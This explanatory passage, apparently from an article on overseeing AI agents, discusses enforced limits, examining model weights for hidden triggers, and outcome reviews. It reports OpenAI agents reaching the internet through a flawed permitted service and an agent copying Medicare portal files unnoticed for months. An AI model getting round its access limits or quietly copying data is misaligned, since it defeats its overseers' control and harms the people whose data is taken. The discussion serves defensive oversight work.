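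A limit also works only as well as the software that enforces it. OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no direct access to the internet, but they reached it through a flaw in a service they were allowed to use. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that agents would have to defeat all of them.

Examining the model's internals means studying its weights (the numbers set by training) and the values it computes while it works. In principle this could reveal a hidden trigger before it fires, which no number of clean runs can do. The examination has to be repeated for every new version, and a company that rents its model usually can't access the weights and must rely on the provider.

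Outcome reviews check for the harm itself. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. A supplier who isn't paid will eventually call, however normal the trace looks. But this works only if someone can see that they have lost something. The agent that copied files from the Medicare portal left the originals in place, and nobody in the Australian government knew for almost three months.
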